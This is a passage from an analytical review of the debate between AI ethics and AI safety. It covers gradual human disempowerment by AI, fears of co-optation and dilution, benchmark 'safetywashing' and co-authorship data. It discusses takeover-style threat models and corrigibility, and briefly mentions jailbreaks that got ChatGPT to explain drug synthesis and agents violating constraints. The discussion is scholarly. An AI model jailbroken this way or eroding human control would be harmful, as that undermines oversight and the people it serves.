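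Taxing AI companies and paying every household an income would solve the immediate problem of poverty. But people who had lost economic power would then rely more heavily on the government, which would have less reason to listen to them because it no longer depended on them for money. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden.

This loss of influence can then spread. The companies now supply nine-tenths of the revenue, so ministers have good reason to listen to them about regulation. Some may also own the platforms where people get their news, and can use them to win public support for further automation. Protesters once had some protection because police officers and soldiers might refuse to act against them, but they lose it when the state can use automated surveillance and weapons instead. Each of these changes leaves people less able to prevent the next one.

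Kulveit and colleagues support the link between taxes and accountability with research on "rentier states", which live on oil or other outside income and depend less on their citizens. But Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, and democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Votes, laws and family ties can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need. A defender of the argument could reply that Norway still needs human officials and soldiers, and that pensioners have working children who vote. These cases cannot show whether such protections would last if a state could do without nearly everyone's labour at once, because no country has yet been in that position.

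### Differences from accumulative risk

Accumulative risk, as Kasirzadeh defines it, ends when a shock brings down a weakened society. Gradual disempowerment requires neither a shock nor a collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that people might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation. To be disempowered in this sense, people must have lost their influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The second condition matters because people routinely delegate decisions and can usually take them back.

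Some researchers conflate the two ideas. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines "gradual or accumulative" loss of control as a decline in resilience that ends in a critical event. Its flowchart then shows a gradual disempowerment scenario, in which AI displaces workers until they cannot afford to live.

The difference affects what a government should watch. Kasirzadeh's network of monitors would look for failing institutions, but in the invented country it might find nothing wrong, because revenue is rising, services run smoothly and crime may have fallen. A country could even become more resilient to cyberattacks and market crashes while its citizens lost control of it.

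### Authors, sources and reception

David Krueger and Deger Turan, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with four others, had also signed the research agenda by Curtis and colleagues. Turan listed the AI Objectives Institute as an affiliation on both. However, *Gradual Disempowerment* does not cite the agenda, Lazar and Nelson, or Zwetsloot and Dafoe.

"Gradual Disempowerment" draws mainly on political economy, the study of how economic and political power affect each other, and on theories of cultural evolution. Its account of the state uses Charles Tilly's history of how European governments came to depend on their subjects and Margaret Levi's work on taxation. Its account of the economy uses Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz's work on AI and inequality. It draws much less on AI ethics, citing no FAccT papers and only one from AIES. In that paper, D. Leggett argues that companies already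 behave like machines with a single purpose and may be legally obliged to harm people for their shareholders' benefit.

There is little evidence of how AI ethics researchers received the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. Most of the debate took place on alignment researchers' forums. Ethics researchers might welcome the paper's attention to corporate power, but they would have reason to object that it treats "humans" as a single group. Kulveit and colleagues say they do not intend to argue about whether existing institutions are just. A migrant without a vote or a worker in an unsafe factory may have little influence to lose, and an average for all humanity would hide that.

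Some forum readers similarly thought the danger was nothing new, because corporations and bureaucracies have long been taking influence from people. The reply was that these organisations still have to keep some people healthy and willing enough to run them, and that AI could remove that need.

### Whether aligned AI would keep people in control

If AI systems did what people told them, people could presumably tell them to stop. A commenter in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a forum discussion, argued that gradual disempowerment is exactly the sort of problem that corrigibility would solve. A corrigible AI system accepts correction and lets people switch it off. Other readers imagined everyone owning such a system, which could warn its owner about a loss of influence and suggest what to do.

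Supporters of the paper reply that companies and governments, rather than individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Even if every system in the invented country obeyed its owner perfectly, the companies' systems would increase profits, the tax office's would collect revenue, and workers would still lose their leverage. Citizens' own assistants might be weaker than the state's, and an assistant that always obeyed the law might refuse to help people force a change of government.

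Owning property may not be enough to keep power either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, who had most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British governments, for example, act in the name of the King, but he does not make their decisions.

The objection would succeed if ordinary people had corrigible systems about as capable as those of large institutions, and if the law continued to protect their property and votes. Alignment research could make such systems possible, but it cannot ensure that people get them or that the law is upheld. It is still necessary because, as critics of the paper pointed out, a rule keeping people involved in decisions would be little help if the AI systems around them were powerful and misaligned.

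### Whether people would resist in time

Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh treats society as passive, a criticism that applies equally to Kulveit and colleagues. He calls both accounts technologically deterministic, meaning that they treat technology as the force that determines the course of history. People act on what they expect as well as on what has already happened. A sound bank can fail if its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of advanced AI could cause strikes, new political parties or conflict long before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this kind of disruption a "social singularity" and thinks it could redirect or reverse a trend that looks smooth in theory.

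This is a good reason to doubt any single forecast. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, including protest, regulation and public opinion, and ask why people would not notice the danger and stop it. They answer that pressure on one system spreads to the others, as in the invented country, where companies could use their wealth to sway the ministers and public opinion that might have restrained them. The remedies they suggest, which include compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and limits on what AI systems may own, are also costly. The more profit such rules prevent, the more companies gain by evading them. A country that gives up the profits may also end up weaker than one that has disempowered its population. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for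 stopping the process.

Resistance has the best chance while the economy still needs people. In the invented country, a strike by half the workers is a serious threat before the change and a minor nuisance afterwards. Yet workers may feel little urgency when they have the most power to object, because their pay may still be rising. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the work of Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. Jedlička's point about expectations offers some hope, since people who foresee the collapse could act before it starts.

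### Attempts to measure disempowerment

A forum commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* wanted more concrete scenarios and empirical claims. The paper's thesis is hard to test because institutions have always depended on people, so there are no institutions without that dependence to compare them with. Kulveit and colleagues accept that there is often no outside standard for judging how well an institution serves people, and that some of the harms might be hard even to recognise.

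Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators of gradual disempowerment: AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws. Most of these measure how much people use AI, so a doctor who checks AI's advice before accepting it counts the same as one who no longer knows how to check. They list how to distinguish helpful use from loss of influence as an open question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI alone, researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment. Commanders might already have given up their authority by the time anybody noticed small losses of control.

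*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of disempowerment so far, and it concerns individuals. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*. The four researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, hand over moral judgements, or act against their own values. Losing a skill did not count by itself, because someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars still chooses where to go.

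Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users asked for complete scripts for romantic messages, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers mostly measured the potential for these problems because they could seldom tell from a transcript what a user values or does afterwards.

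In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the kind of person who submits ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average. Training models on what people like in the moment could therefore reward answers that weaken their judgement.

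The study does not show whether people are losing influence over institutions, but Sharma and colleagues suggest how its findings could connect to such a loss. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI may outcompete people who work without AI. If those teams' work departs from what their human members value, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from human values while people still appeared to be doing the work. This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

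Theorists have begun to define the loss more exactly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers one person and an AI adviser. In simplified notation, its index at time *t* is:

Dis(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(advised, *t*)]

*V*(alone) is how well the person could have achieved their original goals without the adviser. The other term is how well they can expect to achieve the same goals as they continue to respond to its advice. If a saver could have reached 100 on some scale without the adviser, but can expect only 80 after years of advice, the index is 20. A helpful adviser lowers the index. The analysis does not cover advice that changes what the person wants, although handing over moral judgements was one of the dangers Sharma and colleagues looked for.

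There is also a project to build a Gradual Disempowerment Index for society as a whole. Such an index would need to cover reversibility, since people who can still take back control of a decision have only delegated it. A city that used AI to decide benefit claims could test this by returning a random tenth of the claims to human officials each year. It would record the cost, the delay and how many officials could still decide a claim without help. If the cost and delay kept rising, the city would be losing its ability to return these decisions to people, even if claimants were satisfied with the service.

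## Fears that merging the fields would co-opt one or dilute the other

Proposals to join AI ethics with catastrophic-risk research usually put both under the name "AI safety", which worried some people on each side. Critics from AI ethics feared co-optation, in which others adopt a community's language and benefit from its good name without sharing its aims or methods. Critics from the existential-risk side feared dilution, in which a field loses its central purpose as its definition widens.

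### Rights and justice recast as safety

Brian J. Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, warned of co-optation in November 2023. President Biden had just signed an executive order on "safe" AI that dealt with harms in housing, work and education as well as the most capable models, and many campaign groups had welcomed it. Chen thought the groups should resist the safety label. He argued that once politicians treat a problem as one of safety, they look for administrative remedies such as standards and reporting requirements, and leave alone the surveillance and the decline in workers' power that make AI profitable.

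Chen's evidence is a historical parallel from the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. President Truman's administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and presented this as a "right to safety", meaning freedom from "lawless violence". The word "lawless" implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers began to ask whether the police followed proper procedures, and the government modernised police forces instead of questioning how much force the state used. In Murakawa's account, this helped American prisons to grow. Chen expected critics of AI to end up in a similar position, able to demand audits and evaluations but little else.

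The arrest of Robert Williams shows what a merged field could neglect. A safety regulator could make the police test their face-recognition software on darker-skinned faces and publish the error rate, and more accurate software would satisfy the regulator. But the error rate has no bearing on whether the city owes Williams compensation, and even perfect accuracy wouldn't address the objection to police searching the driving-licence photographs of people they don't suspect of anything.

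One episode from the 1940s cannot show that safety language always narrows reform, and there are counterexamples. Tech Policy Press points out that the European Union's AI Act, though organised around levels of risk, bans some uses of AI altogether, including some facial recognition.

Chen gets better support from Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two philosophers who disagree with him about the label. They want a broad definition of AI safety but accept that even theirs leaves a good deal out. Questions about power and legitimacy do not fit naturally into the language of reducing harm. People who demand accountability mainly want justice for those already harmed, and a person may value an explanation of a decision even if it prevents no future mistake. Safety researchers also assume that an outcome is harmful and measurable, so work that disputes either assumption often falls outside the field.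 Harding and Kirk-Giannini list these exclusions to show that their definition is not trivial. On Chen's argument, the same subjects would suffer if governments and funders listened only to complaints about AI that were framed as "safety".

### Suspicion of the existential-risk community

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres objected in 2024 mainly to the prospective partners. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle" traces the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to seven related movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to the mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic who places himself mostly on the safety side, Torres argues that AI safety researchers share these roots with accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI with as few restrictions as possible (*On the troubled relation between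 AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024). In Torres's view, even researchers who now call for a slowdown are unreliable allies, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think they have solved alignment. Torres also regards superintelligence itself as a Western and colonial project. On this view, an ethics researcher who joined forces with safety researchers would be lending her reputation to something she opposes.

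Häggström concedes that some facts fit the criticism. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction and kept racing one another. Until recently, safety researchers also treated talk of slowing AI down as almost taboo, for fear of sounding like Luddites. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" for spending page after page on links to eugenics and racism. He also says they quoted Geoffrey Hinton calling superintelligence a more serious threat than bias but left out his next words, that people needed to confront bias urgently.

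A belief's origins do not show whether it is true, but they can be a reason to ask what a partner ultimately wants. Ahmed also found that not everybody in alignment research was an effective altruist or a longtermist. The pause letter's signatories asked for something accelerationists would oppose, which counts against treating the two groups as one. Torres's prediction is about what they would do after solving alignment, which nobody can check yet.

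### Safety language in military policy

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the co-optation of a different field, safety engineering. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and changed their meaning. They call this "safety revisionism".

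Khlaaf and West argue that safety engineers need an agreed limit on risk before they can call anything safe. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought experts in a democracy should supply the numbers and let society choose the limit. Khlaaf and West say that AI developers have taken over that choice, using a supposed arms race with China and speculation about existential risk to justify putting AI into military systems with less assurance of safety.

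A hypothetical example shows how much the change of meaning could matter. Suppose an army will accept one dangerous error in 10,000 uses of a system that identifies targets. A company's red team tries 300 difficult cases, finds no errors and calls the system safe. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, a standard rule of thumb puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 300 trials that upper bound is 1%, a hundred times the army's limit. The company would need about 30,000 trials without an error to show that the system meets the limit.

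Khlaaf and West make a strong case that the vocabulary has shifted. It is less clear that existential-risk researchers are to blame for lower military standards, since anyone who fears losing control of AI has good reason to keep it away from weapons. Tech Policy Press suggests how existential risk and national security became mixed. People who fear what would happen if China "won" the AI race may see restrictions on selling it advanced chips as a safety measure, even though rising tension between the US and China could itself add to existential risk. If so, national-security officials have co-opted the existential-risk community too. Officials can also drop the word "safety" when it no longer suits them, as the British government did when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

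### Money, demands and legitimacy

People who warn of co-optation may mean that ethics research loses funding, that a change of vocabulary limits what anyone can demand, or that companies gain legitimacy, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The claim that one field would lose money has the least support. Häggström points out that one field's gain is another's loss only if total funding is fixed. Suppose funders spend 100 units on the social effects of AI, of which ethics research gets 40. If a merger attracts new donors and the total rises to 160, ethics could fall to 30% of the budget and still receive 48, though it would have less influence over the field. Häggström cites two preliminary studies from 2023, both of which offer evidence against a loss. Grunewald found that attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially after that spring's open letters. In an experiment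 by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on ethical problems. Neither study tested a merger, and so much else happened in 2023 that Grunewald's figures cannot show what caused the rise.

There is better evidence that definitions affect what people can demand. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included discrimination and bias among the harms a safe system must avoid. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Tech Policy Press observes that a model could satisfy either document and fail the other. California's 2025 act on frontier AI likewise protects employees who report catastrophic risks but not those who report bias. However, laws against discrimination remain in force whatever legislators call their AI bills, and nobody has shown that a group gave up a demand because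 it started talking about safety.

Companies do seek legitimacy by using the word "safety", which commits them to little. The executives who signed the extinction statement, for example, promised nothing. A narrow definition of safety can help companies as much as a broad one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini warn that if the term covers only future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety constantly while resisting regulation of their current products. Nobody has measured whether this talk makes officials or customers trust a company more.

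### The fear of dilution

The opposite complaint reached the press in March 2024, after Google's Gemini model generated pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Albergotti (2024) reported that people in the industry were worried that the term now covered both human extinction and the diversity of generated images. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about extinction for more than a decade, told him that stopping AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly were different projects that needed different names. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute advised people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes.

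The other objection was political. A committee that advises the White House had just discussed what AI safety should include, and one attendee worried that conservatives would dismiss all of it as "woke AI" if the term covered content moderation as well as bioweapons. A remark by Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, slightly supports this worry. He told Albergotti that the confusion of terms was deliberate and benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

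Albergotti agreed with the critics. He asked readers to imagine that the US workplace safety agency also had to prevent discrimination, retrain unemployed workers and cut carbon emissions. This is a good argument against giving every problem to one agency, but it does not show that the problems cannot share a name. Medicine includes both cancer and broken legs, although hospitals employ different specialists to treat them.

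Alondra Nelson replied that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safe algorithms broadly, and that the British government was the one changing the meaning by narrowing it. She is right that the work is old, but the label is newer, since until recently most people who studied bias thought they belonged to a separate field. Her answer to the political worry is more persuasive. The American government's definition included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and workplace surveillance, and she said all of these had some support in both parties.

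Yudkowsky also guessed that bias researchers were widening the term to "kill anti-extinction efforts". He offered no evidence, and the idea is hard to reconcile with Chen's essay from four months earlier, which urged people worried about present harms to avoid the term.

Häggström would keep the two names and still have the communities cooperate. He finds the distinction "sometimes convenient" because it reflects how researchers divide the work. But he sees both groups as natural allies against accelerationists, and he illustrates their shared concern with an example from the blogger Scott Alexander. Soon after ChatGPT's release, users tricked it into explaining how to make methamphetamine and into producing racist slurs. People may differ over which is more worrying, but both happened because OpenAI could not control its model. Such an alliance needs no common definition, so it avoids most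 of the danger of dilution. It also leaves the two fields' conferences, funders and career paths separate.

### How "Safetywashing" tested the benchmarks

A field can also lose its purpose if researchers relabel ordinary technical progress as safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, allow this. They asked whether a model does well on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. Several of the researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement.

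Their method had three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and rescaled them so that each test counted equally.
2. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, a weighted sum with weights that spread the models as far apart as possible. (Statisticians call this the first principal component.) It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.
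3. They ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation.

When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here is the calculation for five invented models and two invented safety tests:

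| Model | Capability rank | Truthfulness rank | *d*² | Jailbreak-resistance rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 26 |

For truthfulness, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. A company could climb this ranking just by training a bigger model. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), ρ is 1 − 156/120, or −0.3, so greater capability would not help.

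The real results varied just as much. Ren and colleagues classed correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
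| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer, a common measure of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
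| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. These included tests from existential-risk researchers' own work on alignment and oversight, while most of the bias tests tracked capability only weakly. So adding bias to the field was not the cause of the blurred line between safety and capability in 2024.

Some measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy also reward higher accuracy by design. One is the Brier score, for which lower is better. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Both models' confidence matches their accuracy exactly. But the Brier score adds a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy, so the first model gets 0.09 and the second gets 0.24. The more accurate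 model therefore seems to have the better-matched confidence. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure without the penalty.

A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful. More capable models may be more truthful, and researchers can still use the test to compare two training methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues also say that companies safetywash for publicity and researchers do it to win grants, but they did not measure motives. They give one example of the practice, in which Google DeepMind reported results on some questions from BBQ, the bias test that Huang and colleagues had used, as a measure of safety. Those questions had clear answers, and BBQ's designers had included them only as a check on the ambiguous ones. Results on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

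### Tests since 2024

Those scores describe models that developers have long since replaced, and later studies have found more mixed results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of capability than with other tests of the same concept. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

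The results for bias are less reassuring than they were in 2024. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more with reasoning ability than with other measures of bias. In a typical question, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new commercial model, so a company may be presenting better reasoning as greater fairness. Critics from AI ethics have as much reason to object to this as Ren and colleagues had.

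Correlations of this kind also depend on the choice of models and measure. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Among seven models, those better at recognising harmless behaviour seemed more willing to carry out harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64 between the two safety scores), but the relationship vanished with 18 models (+0.02). One test asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models on that test's main score. Wang and colleagues describe their work as exploratory, but it is a good reason not to rely on any single correlation, including those in "Safetywashing".

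Newer models are not reliably safer either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared older and newer models from nine product families in the same 40 scenarios. The newer model broke its constraints less often in five families and more often in four. The violation rate rose by 22.8 percentage points for Grok and by 14.9 for GPT. People who fear dilution want the field to remember that developers have to work on this kind of safety separately.

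### What should count as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini tried to settle the boundary of the field by asking which definition would be most useful. They compare three:

| Definition | What belongs to AI safety | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI | Work on power, legitimacy or justice that does not aim to reduce harm |
| Catastrophic | Research on catastrophic harm from future systems | Bias, privacy and much work on present models |
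| Engineering | Research that uses the methods of safety engineering | Philosophical arguments about power-seeking AI; proposals to license large models |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the broader definition of AI safety because it explains what existing research has in common. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training data. They also think the broader definition would reduce harm more effectively. Under the catastrophic definition, two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that linked its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. That favours people who already share the community's beliefs. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want research on present and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, and they want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety"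 teams.

In their argument about effectiveness, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare imagined research communities. The one that adopts the broad definition ranks every project by how much harm it should prevent, so it is bound to do well. People who fear dilution doubt that a real community would do this. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it in favour of the broad definition that work on existing systems is easier to carry out and assess, but that ease is also a reason to expect such work to crowd out research on dangers that nobody can yet observe. Giving that neglected research a separate name might protect it.

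The broad definition also doesn't settle which project should come first. Suppose a funder can pay for an audit of hospital software that will certainly save ten lives, or for alignment research that will slightly reduce the chance of human extinction. Both count as AI safety. With eight billion people alive, the research saves more lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in 800 million. Nobody can estimate the reduction precisely enough to tell whether a project meets that threshold, so people can disagree about the figure. Even those who agree on it can disagree about how much weight to give future generations or the worst off. Prunkl and Whittlestone identified both kinds of disagreement in 2020, and a shared definition doesn't resolve them.

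Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept part of this. They say that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented the most harm, but would no longer do so automatically, and they suspect that it does not prevent the most harm. An existential-risk researcher who expects the opposite could accept their definition and still disagree with them about which research to fund.

Current benchmarks would do little to settle the argument, because ranking harms requires estimates of how likely and how severe they are. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks using a similarly broad definition. It found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the proportion of answers that passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. Coverage was also narrow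 despite the broad definition, since 81% of the benchmarks tested only for known risks that their designers had specified in advance. The review also found that safety tests rarely covered well-documented problems from research on ethics and robustness, such as greater harm to vulnerable groups.

### Whether both fears can come true

Each field fears that the other would take over in a merger, but both could be co-opted and diluted if a third party gained from it. Suppose a company has ten people who examine whether its products treat the public justly and ten who study loss of control. It combines them in one safety team and assigns fourteen of the twenty to filtering offensive answers and improving scores on published benchmarks. Each original subject has then lost seven of its ten researchers, but the company can say that its safety team has twenty members and covers every kind of harm.

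Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a merger has co-opted a group. Albergotti reported that Google had moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. The move could have given the group more influence over products or ended its independence. To find out, outsiders would need to know what the group's members worked on before and after the move, and whether they could still delay a launch.

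Chen's fear would gain support if groups that adopted the language of safety stopped asking for things that no test can provide, such as compensation, bargaining rights for workers or a ban on a profitable product. A researcher could count these demands in the groups' submissions to governments before and after the change, and compare the counts with those for similar groups that kept talking about rights. If both sets of groups kept making such demands, adopting the language of safety would have done little harm.

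Evidence of dilution would have to show that fewer people or less money went to catastrophic risk than would have under a separate name. A falling share of papers or grants would not show this, because the total may be growing. The political version of the fear is easier to test. Researchers could show voters or legislators a bill that requires tests of whether AI models help with bioweapons, with half of the copies also requiring tests for bias. If the addition lowered support for the bioweapons tests among conservatives and did not raise it elsewhere, the people who worried about "woke AI" would have been right.

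## What publication and co-authorship data show

People who argue over merging AI ethics with AI safety assume the two fields are separate. Since 2025, several researchers have measured this separation by examining papers' co-authorship, topics and evidence.

### Sorting papers into safety and ethics

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences, including FAccT, AIES and the largest machine learning conferences. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". In a trial, the false-positive rate was 41% for the safety terms and 56% for the ethics terms, so they had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

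Roytburg and Miller used the same terms to label each paper. They labeled a paper pure safety if it matched only safety terms, pure ethics if it matched only ethics terms, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled each author the same way, using the combined terms from all of that author's papers. To map collaborations, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed |
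|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 (44.6%) | 2,959 (45.9%) | 609 (9.5%) |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 (27.0%) | 1,003 (22.0%) | 2,328 (51.0%) |

"Safety" here is much broader than catastrophic-risk research, because the safety terms include "explainability" and "AI robustness". An author can also count as mixed while working mostly in one field, as would someone with ten papers on reward hacking and one that mentions deepfakes.

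### Homophily among co-authors

Roytburg and Miller counted two researchers as linked if they had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of links were between members of the same group, a measure called homophily. Of the links involving safety researchers, 73.5% were with other safety researchers. The corresponding figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

The overall figure is higher than both of the others because a link between the communities counts once in the overall total but lowers each community's figure. If 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay within safety, there are 73.5/26.5, or about 2.8, safety links for each link between the communities. There are likewise 68.2/31.8, or about 2.1, ethics links. That makes 4.92 links within a community for each link between them, and 4.92/5.92 is 83.1%.

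Many links would stay within a community by chance alone. On these figures, safety researchers account for about 55% of link ends, so random mixing would give homophily of 0.55² + 0.45², or about 51%. Links across the divide are therefore about a third as common as they would be under random mixing. Network structure can also distort measures of homophily, so *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities* (2025) controlled for how many co-authors each person had when it measured racial and gender homophily among computer scientists. Roytburg and Miller ran a similar check and still found far more homophily than chance would produce.

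They do not explain how they counted the mixed authors, who make up just over half of the network. The relation between the three percentages holds when every author counts as either safety or ethics. It also holds, within rounding, for the nine other sets of homophily figures they report, so they must have used two groups, not three. They cannot have left the mixed authors out, because homophily would then have been 100%. A pure safety author has no paper with an ethics term, and a pure ethics author has none with a safety term, so the two could never have written a paper together. Most likely, they assigned each mixed author to the field that the author's papers leaned towards. If so, their statement that four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one field is too strong.

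The labels also create some homophily by themselves, because a joint paper counts toward the label of everyone who wrote it. Suppose two researchers write a safety paper together, and each then writes two more papers with other people, choosing between safety and ethics by coin toss each time. If each researcher's label follows the majority of their three papers, the two will have the same label 62.5% of the time, although neither prefers one field to the other. Comparing the real figure with shuffled labels doesn't correct for this. A fairer test would label the two researchers in each pair using only the papers they did not write together.

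Roytburg and Miller also built a network of papers, linking any two that shared an author. Homophily was lower in this network, at 71.2% overall and only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the links from safety papers led to ethics papers. They attribute this to a small number of people who publish in both fields. An author with ten papers in each field creates 100 links between the fields and 90 within them, so a few such people can make the literature look much more integrated than its authors are.

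### Bridges between the communities

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety researchers and ethics researchers to find out who connects the two communities. They found that 58.0% of these chains passed through the best-connected 1% of authors, which they present as evidence that contact depends on a small and fragile elite.

However, most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the network unchanged, the top 1% still carried 52.9%. A few prolific people account for most of the connections in most research networks, and only about five percentage points of the 58.0% relate to the divide. The evidence of fragility isn't specific to the divide either, because removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the top 1%'s share to zero with both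 the real and the shuffled labels.

The distance between the communities is better evidence of a gap, though a modest one. Of all pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected within five steps from co-author to co-author. If the community labels were shuffled, 21.5% would be. Yet only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within five steps, so ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another, perhaps because they are spread over more disciplines. Within seven steps, 33.8% of mixed pairs are connected, compared with an average of 34.8% within the communities, and the difference is not statistically significant.

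These results support a narrower claim than the paper abstract's description of the structure as "deeply insular". People on each side choose most of their immediate collaborators from their own side, but through longer chains of co-authors they can reach the other side almost as easily as their own.

### What the two fields write about

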